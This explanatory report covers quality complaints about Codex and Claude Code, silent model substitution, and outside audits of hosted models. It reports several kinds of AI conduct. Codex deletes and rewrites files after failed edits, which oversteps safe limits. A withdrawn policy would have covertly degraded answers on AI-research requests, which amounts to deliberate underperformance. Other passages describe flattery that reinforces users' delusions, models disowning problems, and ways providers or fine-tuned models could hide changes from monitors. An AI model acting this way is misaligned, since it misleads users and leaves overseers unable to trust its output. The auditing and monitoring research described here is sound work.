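Complaints about Codex increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on September 15, 2025. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* on October 31 that OpenAI's Codex team had found no large fault that would explain a steady decline. The team blamed a combination of smaller faults and gradual changes in how people used the product.

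While searching for the cause, OpenAI moved all its staff to the same setup as its customers and removed more than 60 feature flags to reduce the number of possible causes. It extended Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that processed it. A small group then spent a working week proposing explanations and testing them one at a time.

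The team looked for bad hardware by running evaluations on each type of machine and by training statistical models to predict whether users kept using Codex from one hour to the next. The inputs to these statistical models included the language model, the version of Codex, the time of day and the type of machine. Both methods pointed to slight problems with some older hardware, and OpenAI took it out of service.

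Compaction was a larger theme in users' feedback. A growing share of sessions used it, and OpenAI confirmed in its evaluations that performance falls as a session is compacted more times. This was partly because a second compaction could produce a summary of a summary. OpenAI changed this and added a warning that long conversations make the model less accurate. A user whose project grows from month to month can therefore get worse results even if no component changes.

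The team also found a bug in constrained sampling, in which the serving software allows only tokens that fit a required format. The bug produced sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and the model sometimes switched language mid-sentence. In Tibo's example, an explanation of some code changes from English to Korean. OpenAI said the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Anthropic's TPU fault had caused a similar symptom in a different way, so stray foreign text suggests a serving fault but isn't enough to identify which one.

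Some of the odd behaviour came from the model. When Codex failed to apply an edit to a file, it sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which is risky if the run stops between the two steps. It also repeated slow commands with longer and longer time limits, so users waited longer even though response times had improved overall by OpenAI's measurements. Users had also changed their setups by connecting more outside tools through MCP, a standard for such connections. OpenAI recommends keeping setups minimal and conversations short.

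The team found no problem in much of what it checked. It reviewed more than 100 changes to the API and compared the raw tokens the model had received over several months. The only difference in the tokens was two extra newlines around the tool descriptions, which the team concluded were harmless. In its evaluations, the team found no decline caused by two months of prompt changes or by web search, and no decline across Codex versions since 0.40.

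Tibo doesn't give the number of runs behind these negative results, so readers can't tell how large a decline the evaluations could have missed. In a September 23 update to *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), OpenAI said it would regularly update the snapshot behind the name GPT-5-Codex. Tibo doesn't say whether it did so before the end of October.

### The fault that OpenAI's search missed

At least one real fault was already in Codex during the investigation and remained afterwards. As a security step, Codex deleted `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` and similar environment variables at startup. Environment variables are named settings that a program passes to the programs it starts, and `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` tells a program on Linux where to find shared libraries, including the fast ones for mathematics and GPUs. Without these variables, a user's program run by Codex sometimes used a slower library, or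 the CPU instead of the GPU, usually without an error message. The same program ran at full speed in the user's own terminal.

In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch, the outside developer who traced the cause, dates the first affected release to October 1, 2025. The developer reported the fault on GitHub on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a repair the next day. In the developer's test, a matrix calculation took about eleven times as long with the fault (2.71 seconds) as without it (0.239 seconds).

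OpenAI's records support the main points of the developer's account. OpenAI's *fix* cites the GitHub issue and removes the security step from Codex. OpenAI says there that it had added the step because it seemed prudent, not in response to a known security problem. In the release notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI mentions slowdowns of more than ten times and thanks johnzfitch for the investigation. The developer also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for some GPU work, but gives no timings for these, and OpenAI doesn't repeat the figure.

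The October evaluations covered versions from before and after the change. They probably missed the fault because it affected only computers with certain arrangements of libraries, which a standard test machine is unlikely to have. Debug builds also skipped the security step.

This fault slowed users' programs but did not affect the model. However, a slow program can exceed its time limit, and the agent may then retry it or try something else, which can look to the user like a less capable model. It is unknown how many of the autumn's complaints this fault accounts for. There may have been few, since most people's programs don't depend on those variables.

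### Three changes to Claude Code with the model unchanged

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traces a later wave of complaints to three changes in the harness. The changes affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. Anthropic found no fault in the API or in the software that runs the models. Developers using Claude Opus 4.6 through Claude Code could therefore have had problems from early March to late April that they would not have seen if they had sent their own requests directly to the model.

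The earliest change was a deliberate one on March 4, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to freeze. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company explained the decision in a dialog inside the product, but users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default. On April 7, the company reversed the change, which it now calls the wrong tradeoff.

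Anthropic announced this change in a dialog, so it is wrong to say that the company secretly made the model worse. The announcement still had limited value, because people close dialogs without reading them and nobody sees the dialog if a workflow runs unattended.

On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug in how Claude Code handles earlier reasoning. The harness normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it took each step. Anthropic also caches the work already done on a conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cached copy is gone and Anthropic has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic meant to shorten the conversation at that point by removing old reasoning once. Because of the bug, Claude Code removed it again on every later turn and left only the most recent block.

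Suppose the developer's agent has found that other documents use the date function, so it has decided to repair only the invoice template. After she returns from an hour's lunch, the agent's context shows that it edited the template but not why. It may search for the cause again, or change the date function after all in an attempt to improve the repair. Users described this behaviour as forgetfulness, repetition and strange choices of tools. The constant removal of reasoning also meant that requests no longer matched the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected, a complaint that had looked unrelated.

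The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10. It later tested its automated reviewer on the faulty code. With the related code as context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

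The last of the three changes was a line about length in Claude Code's system prompt. Anthropic added it with the release of Opus 4.7 on April 16 because the model tends to write a lot. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations while removing individual lines of the prompt (ablation). On one evaluation, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower with the line included, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

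The 3% figure is weak evidence about coding in general. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give the number of runs, and anyone who checks many evaluations will find one that falls by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models showed the same drop. An ordinary user would have been very unlikely to detect it. If the line lowered a success rate from 80% to 77%, a user would need about 2,900 runs with the line and 2,900 without it to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

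InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays a Reddit user's claim that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after the announced reversal. The user wrote a script to counteract them and reported better output. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script targeted five different model behaviours, and one person's impression can't show which of the five mattered.

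Users disagreed so much about what was wrong because the three changes were active at different times. Between March 26 and April 7, a session could have both lower effort and lost reasoning. None of the changes was active from April 10 to April 16, and then the length limits took effect. A user who compared two weeks in this period could have found a decline, an improvement or no change.

In response, Anthropic promised to test every system prompt change on each model separately, introduce risky changes gradually and have more of its staff use the public version. It also reset subscribers' usage limits. The promised tests are internal, and the changelog still doesn't include their results.

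### Requests answered by another model

In all these incidents, the model the user had chosen produced the answers, but in other documented cases a different model did.

In May 2025, Google redirected the name `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` to a version released on May 6. H_Express (2025), in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, objected that a name with a date in it should always refer to the same model. Another developer in the thread requested the March model and posted data from the response, which listed the May model in its version field. Others reported broken applications, including one whose requests had slowed from 20 seconds to more than five minutes.

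Some participants replied that Google had labelled the model a preview and warned that previews could change. They were right about the terms, but a date in a model's name is of little use if the name can refer to a model from another date. One developer would have preferred Google to switch the old name off, because developers would notice an error at once but could spend hours debugging a silent substitution. According to the thread's title, Google responded formally after eight days.

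Some of the users then checked whether the March model was still available on Vertex AI. H_Express says they fixed the random seed, set the temperature to zero and compared the text, logprobs and token counts that different model names returned. Two names for the March model gave identical results, while the May model's results were completely different. Batching alone can cause small differences, so an exact match and a clear difference are much better evidence than small differences would have been, although H_Express doesn't give the number of prompts. According to a reply in the forum thread *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, Google later redirected the May name as well, to `gemini-2.5-pro`.

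OpenAI has substituted models for safety reasons. On February 12, 2026, a subscriber noticed that Codex had become slower that afternoon and seemed different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and, in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), posted a log entry that listed `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` as the model that had answered. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* confirms that OpenAI rerouted traffic this way. Classifiers looked for signs of suspicious cybersecurity activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in that field. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic but acknowledged that legitimate work could trigger it.

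OpenAI began rerouting requests before it added notices to tell users. At first only a test version of the Codex command-line program displayed them, and a message from OpenAI quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* says notices for the other versions were planned. Many of the checks applied to whole accounts, so a flagged user could presumably lose the newer model for ordinary work too. Developers who call the API directly get a clearer signal, because their requests return the error code `cyber_policy` if OpenAI suspends their access to a model after suspicious traffic.

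In June 2026, the system card (safety document) that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 described a safeguard against requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Anthropic would "limit effectiveness" on these requests without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic dropped the covert part of the policy the day after the release. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's apology for having "made the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction altogether.

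The policy may have affected very few requests in so short a time. It still weakens Anthropic's assurance in its April report that it never intentionally degrades its models, because seven weeks later it planned to do so for one category of work. A developer whose benign machine-learning project resembled that category could not have distinguished the safeguard from ordinary variation between runs.

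According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API currently returns a visible refusal with a category, and another model answers only if the developer has asked for a fallback. Benign work can still trigger a refusal. One category covers requests for the model's internal reasoning, so an instruction file that tells the model to fill in a "reasoning" section before it answers can cause refusals by itself. Anthropic explains in a help page that files, web search results and stored memories, as well as the user's messages, can trigger a fallback in its own apps.

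Developers who turn on fallback need to record which model answered. After a fallback, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the replacement model for about an hour. Anthropic doesn't guarantee this, so a conversation can return to the original model. If the change comes partway through a streamed answer, the opening message still contains the requested model's name, and a program that reads only that message will record the wrong model. Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records which model answered. It ignores the fallback option on Bedrock and Vertex AI, so the same test script can produce an answer on Anthropic's own API and a refusal on those platforms.

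A harness can also divide a job among several models. InfoQ reports complaints that Claude Code passed subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expected, and that this was visible only in detailed logs. Anthropic's April report doesn't address this. It may be sensible for simple searches, but a developer who tests Opus in Claude Code may be measuring the combined performance of several models.

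### Known causes, unknown sizes

The incident reports are the best available evidence on causes. Only Anthropic could have connected bad answers with a load-balancing change on a particular day, and reversing a change tests whether it caused the problem. The reports contain far less about how much each fault mattered.

| Fault | Extent given | Effect on results given |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouting (2025) | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests; 16% in the worst hour | None |
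| Corrupted output (2025) | None | None |
| Approximate top-k (2025) | None | None |
| Older hardware (2025) | None | "Slight" |
| Repeated compaction (2025) | A rising share of sessions | Worse with more compactions; no figure |
| Constrained sampling (2025) | Under 0.25% of sessions | None |
| Deleted environment variables (2025–26) | None | Some programs over ten times slower |
| Lower default effort (2026) | Most users kept the default | "Slightly lower intelligence" |
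| Discarded reasoning (2026) | Sessions idle for over an hour; no share | None |
| Length limits (2026) | None | 3% on one evaluation |

Without these figures, nobody can work out what share of the complaints the faults explain. About 70% of Claude Code users had no misrouted message in August and September 2025. Some of them will have been affected by one of the other faults, and some who complained had probably just had several bad results by chance. A published fault shows that users were right to suspect a problem in that period, but it doesn't show that the fault caused any particular bad result.

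The published cases are also a selected group. Providers investigated these faults because many users complained, and a fault that lowers accuracy by a few per cent on an unusual kind of task may never attract enough complaints. Some faults get only a short notice, as OpenAI's image-encoding error of September 2026 did. The number of published incidents therefore doesn't measure how often backends go wrong, and a company that publishes more of them may simply be more open.

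Outsiders can check the harness more easily than the provider's servers. The harness runs on the user's computer, so johnzfitch could reproduce the Codex fault there and trace it to a specific code change. Users' logs also contained signs of shallower reasoning in Claude Code in early 2026. Customers cannot verify providers' statements that misrouting reached 16% in one hour or that older hardware performed only slightly worse.

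Motives are even harder to check. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic had removed old reasoning to save money and was using response times as an excuse. Anthropic mentions both speed and the cost to users of resuming a session, but shortening the conversation would also save the company computing, so the technical account is consistent with either motive.

Providers' admissions of faults deserve more trust than their assurances that a component works. A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing bug, and the account of the top-k fault is detailed enough for compiler engineers to assess. Assurances depend on tests, which can miss problems. OpenAI's evaluations, for example, showed no decline across versions of Codex while some users' programs were running at a tenth of their normal speed.

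## Outside audits of hosted models over time

Outsiders can check whether a hosted model has changed by sending it the same prompts at different times and comparing the answers. They don't need access to the provider's servers, and they don't depend on the provider to run or publish its own tests. Researchers have run such audits since 2023, at first with ordinary benchmark questions and later with methods that can detect a tiny change for a few cents a year.

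### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. They tested both versions on eight kinds of task through OpenAI's API. Recognising prime numbers drew the most attention. At first they used 500 numbers that were all prime. The March version of GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of them correctly, and the June version 2.4%. Scientific American repeated these figures in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

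Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), of Princeton University, objected to this reading in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They argued that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On a test made up only of primes, the first habit earns nearly full marks and the second almost none, although neither shows any skill at identifying primes. They distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt), and found nothing in the paper that suggested a loss of capability.

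Chen and colleagues' revised paper uses 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so Narayanan and Kapoor were right about June. But always giving the same answer scores only 50% on this set, which can't explain the March version's accuracy. The March version wrote out its working, averaging 638 characters per answer, while the June version averaged four, although the prompt told it to think step by step. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%. Most of the fall therefore came from the model no longer working through the problem before it answered. That is a change of behaviour, and the test can't show whether a different prompt would have restored the working.

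The same distinction applies to the code results, where GPT-4's code improved between March and June but its replies became less usable. Chen and colleagues submitted its solutions to 50 easy problems, unedited, to LeetCode, a website that runs and grades programs. The share that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. By June, GPT-4 had started to put its code between the markers that chat programs use to display code, and those markers aren't valid Python. When the researchers removed the extra text, the pass rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

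This is still a serious fault for someone whose software runs the reply directly. Nine solutions in ten would have failed after the update, and the cause would have been hard to find in a longer chain of steps. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to answer "yes" or "no" in square brackets. It complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalized the answer. A person would hardly notice the change, but a program that looks for exactly "[yes]" would not recognize the capitalized answer.

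Updates can also repair a workflow by accident. Chen and colleagues tested an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia and requires the model to write each step in a fixed format. With GPT-4, the agent's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one of the March failures, the model had found the right answer, but the agent could not parse its reply.

The paper includes an early check on how much answers vary between runs of the same version. On a survey of opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version. The paper also shows that an average can hide changes to individual answers. GPT-4's score on a medical licensing exam fell by about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June version had corrected some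 old mistakes and made new ones.

The March and June versions were separate snapshots that OpenAI offered side by side, so the audit measured the effect of an upgrade and didn't catch a provider changing a model it had promised to keep fixed. *ChatLog* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023) followed ChatGPT month by month. ChatGPT's score for answering questions about a given passage fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. The researchers suggested that an update was responsible, but they had to infer this from the scores. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker and thought people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off, but he considered the lack of release notes a bigger problem for anyone building software on it.

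### Tracking the probability of a single token

Benchmark questions are an expensive way to watch a model continuously. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day, cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Their own method uses logprobs. An answer shows only which token the software picked, whereas the logprobs show how close the other candidates were. They fluctuate between identical requests because of batching and differences in hardware, so a simple check for equality would raise constant false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages:

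1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and ask for one token of output, together with the logprobs of the most likely candidates. Providers that offer logprobs return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Collect N such replies in one period and N in another. The researchers used ten of each in their laboratory tests.
3. Average each token's logprob within each batch. If a token is missing from a reply's list, enter the lowest logprob in that list, since the true value can't be higher.
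4. For each token, take the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences over all tokens is the distance, S.
5. Pool the replies, divide them at random into two new groups of N and calculate the distance again. After many such divisions, the p-value is the share that gave a distance of at least S.

The last step is a permutation test. If nothing has changed, the dates on the replies are irrelevant, and shuffling them should often produce a distance as large as the observed one.

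Suppose an auditor collects four replies in September and four in November, and only two tokens ever appear in the lists.

| Batch | Logprobs of "=" | Mean | Logprobs of "y" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.49 | −0.50 | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.20 |
| November | −0.56, −0.57, −0.55, −0.56 | −0.56 | −1.10, −1.09, −1.12, −1.09 | −1.10 |

The averages differ by 0.06 for "=" and by 0.10 for "y", so S is 0.08. There are 70 ways to divide the eight replies into two groups of four. Swapping the last reply of each batch, for example, reduces S to 0.035. Only the original division and the same division with the two batches exchanged reach 0.08, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the auditor concludes that something has changed.

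The probability of "=" in this example fell only slightly, from about 61% to 57%. An auditor who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 3,000 replies in each batch to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift, whereas eight replies with logprobs are enough here.

To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five small open-weight models. They fine-tuned some copies (trained them further on extra examples), deleted some of the weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. Logprob tracking detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning on a single conversation. It also reliably detected the deletion of about one in a thousand weights, whereas a test based on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions required the deletion of about one in sixteen. Logprob tracking was less effective at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that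 trains only a small set of added weights and changes the model much less.

### Four months of hourly checks

The researchers then applied the method to live services through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many providers. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider, and 23% of the endpoints they could reach there returned logprobs. They monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million replies.

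Nobody outside the companies knew when real changes had happened, so Chauvin and colleagues set a strict rule. They compared each day's 24 replies with the next day's and reported a change only if the distance between the two sets was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined tracking time, in years | Suspected changes |
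|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, even though their weights are public and nobody needs to update them. This is partly because most of the monitored endpoints served such models, but the rate of change was also higher. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had three changes in 11.3 years of combined tracking, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year. The other seven providers, which mainly serve open-weight models, had 34 in 31.5 years, or about 1.1. Customers who choose an open-weight model for its stability get that stability only if they run the model on their own machines or find a host that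 doesn't change its setup.

The absence of recorded events for OpenAI is consistent with its promise to keep snapshots fixed, but doesn't establish that they stayed fixed. With no events in 6.9 years of tracking, the true rate could still be as high as 0.4 events a year, and the strict rule would have excluded smaller changes.

In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed or denied that a change had taken place.

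Providers can also make this kind of monitoring harder, on purpose or by accident. Within one hour on September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models for requests made through OpenRouter, but not on its own API. A provider that wanted to hide changes could recognise the one-letter prompt and answer it from an unchanged copy of the model. Chauvin and colleagues think this would risk more damage to the provider's reputation than an undisclosed update would cause.

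### Methods that need only the text

Most endpoints return no logprobs, so an auditor has to work with the tokens themselves. Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin published in 2025, compares longer answers position by position to see whether those from the same batch resemble one another more than those from different batches. It can compare any two endpoints, or one endpoint at two dates. Chauvin and colleagues ran it with 25 prompts and 50-token answers at temperature 1. Sampling adds so much variation that it hides small changes. In the experiment with deleted weights, the test reliably detected the change only when about half the weights were gone.

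Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use the variation at temperature zero to detect model changes. They look for "border inputs", short prompts after which two tokens are tied as the most likely to come next. If the scores of two candidates differ by d, the probability of the leading one at temperature T is 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), so a tie gives 50%. If an update then moves one score by 0.01, the leading token's probability at temperature 1 rises to only 50.25%, a change that no reasonable number of samples would reveal. At temperature 0.001 it rises to 99.995%, so the other token almost never appears. Prompts with a clear favourite can't reveal such an update at that temperature, because the model picks the same token before and after it.

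Rounding and batching make exact ties common in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur. The auditor sends many random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any that produce differing replies. After recording 50 replies to each of five such prompts, the auditor needs only three new replies per prompt for each later check.

The comparison uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares in the two sets of replies. If a prompt used to return two tokens equally often and now always returns one of them, the distance is 0.5. Even if nothing has changed, three replies to such a prompt will all be identical a quarter of the time by chance. The method therefore averages over several prompts, and the researchers counted a change on a live service only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least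 four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days.

The table compares the methods by AUC, the probability that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The cost is for a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What the provider must offer | Prompts | Cost per year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | One letter | $0.14 | 0.92 |
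| Border inputs | Text, at temperature zero or close to it | Five, three times each | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Model equality testing | Text | 25, with 50-token answers | $146 | 0.67 |
| Algebra questions | Text | 100 | $332 | 0.88 |

The figures for border inputs come from the later study, which used more models and a wider range of changes, so small differences in AUC between the studies mean little. Model equality testing also did better in that study at temperature zero, with an AUC of 0.88 for $67 a year. The same research group designed the benchmark and the two methods that do best on it, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

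Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. The hosting company Together AI publicly confirmed one of these in its changelog, which records that on January 29 it redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the earlier study, but the trial was short and covered other endpoints.

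That study left out endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, which excludes the models that many agents run on. The sensitive methods are also poorly suited to the newest models. OpenAI releases no logprobs for GPT-6 Astra, and border inputs lose most of their power to detect changes when users cannot lower the temperature, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic now lets them do so. Model equality testing can still be run on these models at temperature 1, but it is the least sensitive of the four methods.

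### Audits of a model's dispositions

To find out whether a model has become more flattering or more likely to refuse, auditors have to hold longer conversations with it and grade the replies, because they can't infer this from a change in the probability of one token. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT's models respond to users who show signs of delusion or conspiratorial thinking. An open-weight model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns in each conversation. Graders marked negative behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing a delusion, and positive ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

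The researchers ran 14 such conversations through the API name `gpt-5-chat-latest` in early October 2025. SpiralBench, the benchmark whose design they used, had run the same 14 opening prompts under the same name in mid-August. The model showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, but more positive than negative in October, by a similar factor.

Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and two different teams ran the tests. But `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the corresponding name for an older model, scored about the same on both dates, which makes a difference in procedure a less likely explanation for the reversal. The size of the reversal is less certain. GPT-5 graded the conversations in this comparison, and by its grades positive behaviour outweighed negative by 10 to 1 in October. When research assistants graded the October conversations, the ratio was about 2.6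 to 1.

Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if a model can change so much under one name. Both names are aliases that follow the models in ChatGPT, so OpenAI never offered them as fixed, and we can infer little about snapshots from the result. The result is a good reason to date every finding about an alias.

The study also found that the API and the ChatGPT website behaved very differently at the same point in time. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help about 40 times as often. OpenAI describes these API names as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT. Even an accurate audit of the API can therefore be misleading about the product that most people use.

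The reversal was large enough to see without careful statistics. To detect smaller changes, an auditor needs to know how much scores vary when the model has not changed. Kaplan (2026) describes a way to measure this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. A disposition is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. For two of the three dispositions tested, Kaplan used 30 questions with six wordings each, and another model judged whether each reply was acceptable.

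In what Kaplan calls the null test, every version of a model answers all the questions twice, and the difference between the two sets of answers should be zero apart from chance. For one disposition, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, which is the rate expected by chance. Kaplan also reports the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time. This equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 to rule out chance at the 5% level and 0.84 to reach 80% detection. With 30 questions, it was about 3 percentage points for a model that nearly always gave acceptable answers and roughly 6 to 11 for less consistent models. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions. An auditor who finds no change can use this figure to state how large a change the test could have missed, which earlier audits of hosted models did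 not do.

Kaplan checked the instrument by fine-tuning two small open-weight models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. A copy trained on 75% harmful advice gave acceptable answers to questions about its own self-interest only 1.2 points less often than a copy trained only on good advice. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the difference grew to 30.4 points. The training had changed the model, but reasoning kept most of the change out of its answers. In a further experiment, as few as 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the difference from about 21 points to 5.

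If larger models behave the same way, an audit at one effort setting can miss a change that users at another setting will see. A provider could also expose such a change by lowering the default effort. Kaplan's evidence comes from deliberate fine-tuning of two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and the study included no closed models or provider updates. Scores for the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers, so a change of that size on a hosted model could come from the backend without any change in the weights.

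### Harmless alarms and missed faults

The most sensitive methods detect changes far smaller than most users would care about, such as one step of fine-tuning on one conversation, which will rarely alter the outcome of a job. One alarm at Chutes came from an endpoint where the text of the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues think this was a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text. Even a real change of model can leave a particular workflow unaffected, or improve it. The developer whose agent repairs invoices would learn from an alarm that something behind the model's name had changed, but not whether her agent's success rate, previously eight in ten, had risen or fallen.

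A monitor that raises no alarm is equally limited, because it checks only the requests it sends. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite Anthropic's August 2025 misrouting as a reason for outside monitoring, but their method would probably have missed its early weeks. When 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, a daily check of 15 requests would have had about an 11% chance of including a misrouted one. A one-letter prompt also can't reveal a fault in image encoding, long-document handling or a safety classifier that reacts to certain topics. A provider could also shorten answers at busy times without affecting the first token.

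These monitors also send their prompts straight to the API, so they cannot detect changes to the harness. Even a perfect audit of the API would have missed the three changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026.

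## What users' logs and complaints show

Users can look for changes to the harness in their own logs. Claude Code saves each session to a file on the user's computer, including the user's messages, the model's replies and every tool call. In April 2026, an analysis of 6,852 of these files became the best-known evidence that Claude Code had got worse.

The files belonged to Ben Vanik, a programmer who works on low-level software for GPUs. He had Claude Opus 4.6 analyse them and write the report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, which he published on GitHub as benvanik (2026). Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, filed the complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page on April 2, according to The Cryptonomist (2026). The report covers one person's sessions on four projects, although TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform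 complex engineering tasks* called it "the company's analysis".

### What the logs recorded

The report's main measure is reads per edit, the number of times the agent read a file divided by the number of times it edited one. An agent that reads the surrounding code first should be less likely to break it. The ratio fell from 6.6 (January 30 to February 12) to 2.8 (February 13 to March 7) and then 2.0 (March 8 to March 23). Over the same three periods, the share of edits made to files the agent had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 24.2% and then 33.7%. Vanik also interrupted the agent more often, up from 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the first period to 5.9 in the last.

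Another count comes from a stop hook, a script that Claude Code runs when the model is about to end its turn. Vanik's script searches the model's last message for phrases such as "should I continue" or "known limitation". If it finds one, it blocks the stop and prompts the model to keep working. According to the report, the hook fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before that date.

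The earlier count of zero does not measure how the model behaved, because Vanik added each phrase after a particular failure, and the hook could not have caught the failures that led him to write it. The report also lists six occasions before March 8 when he corrected the model for disowning a problem, so the behaviour was not new. A fair comparison would have required searching the model's saved messages from February for the same phrases. The hook also fires when the model correctly reports an "existing bug".

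From March, the logs no longer contained the text of the model's reasoning, so Claude estimated its length from the signature, a string attached to each block of reasoning. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, the signature holds the full reasoning in encrypted form, so longer reasoning should produce a longer signature. In 7,146 blocks with both text and signature, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters before February 9 to about 720 in late February.

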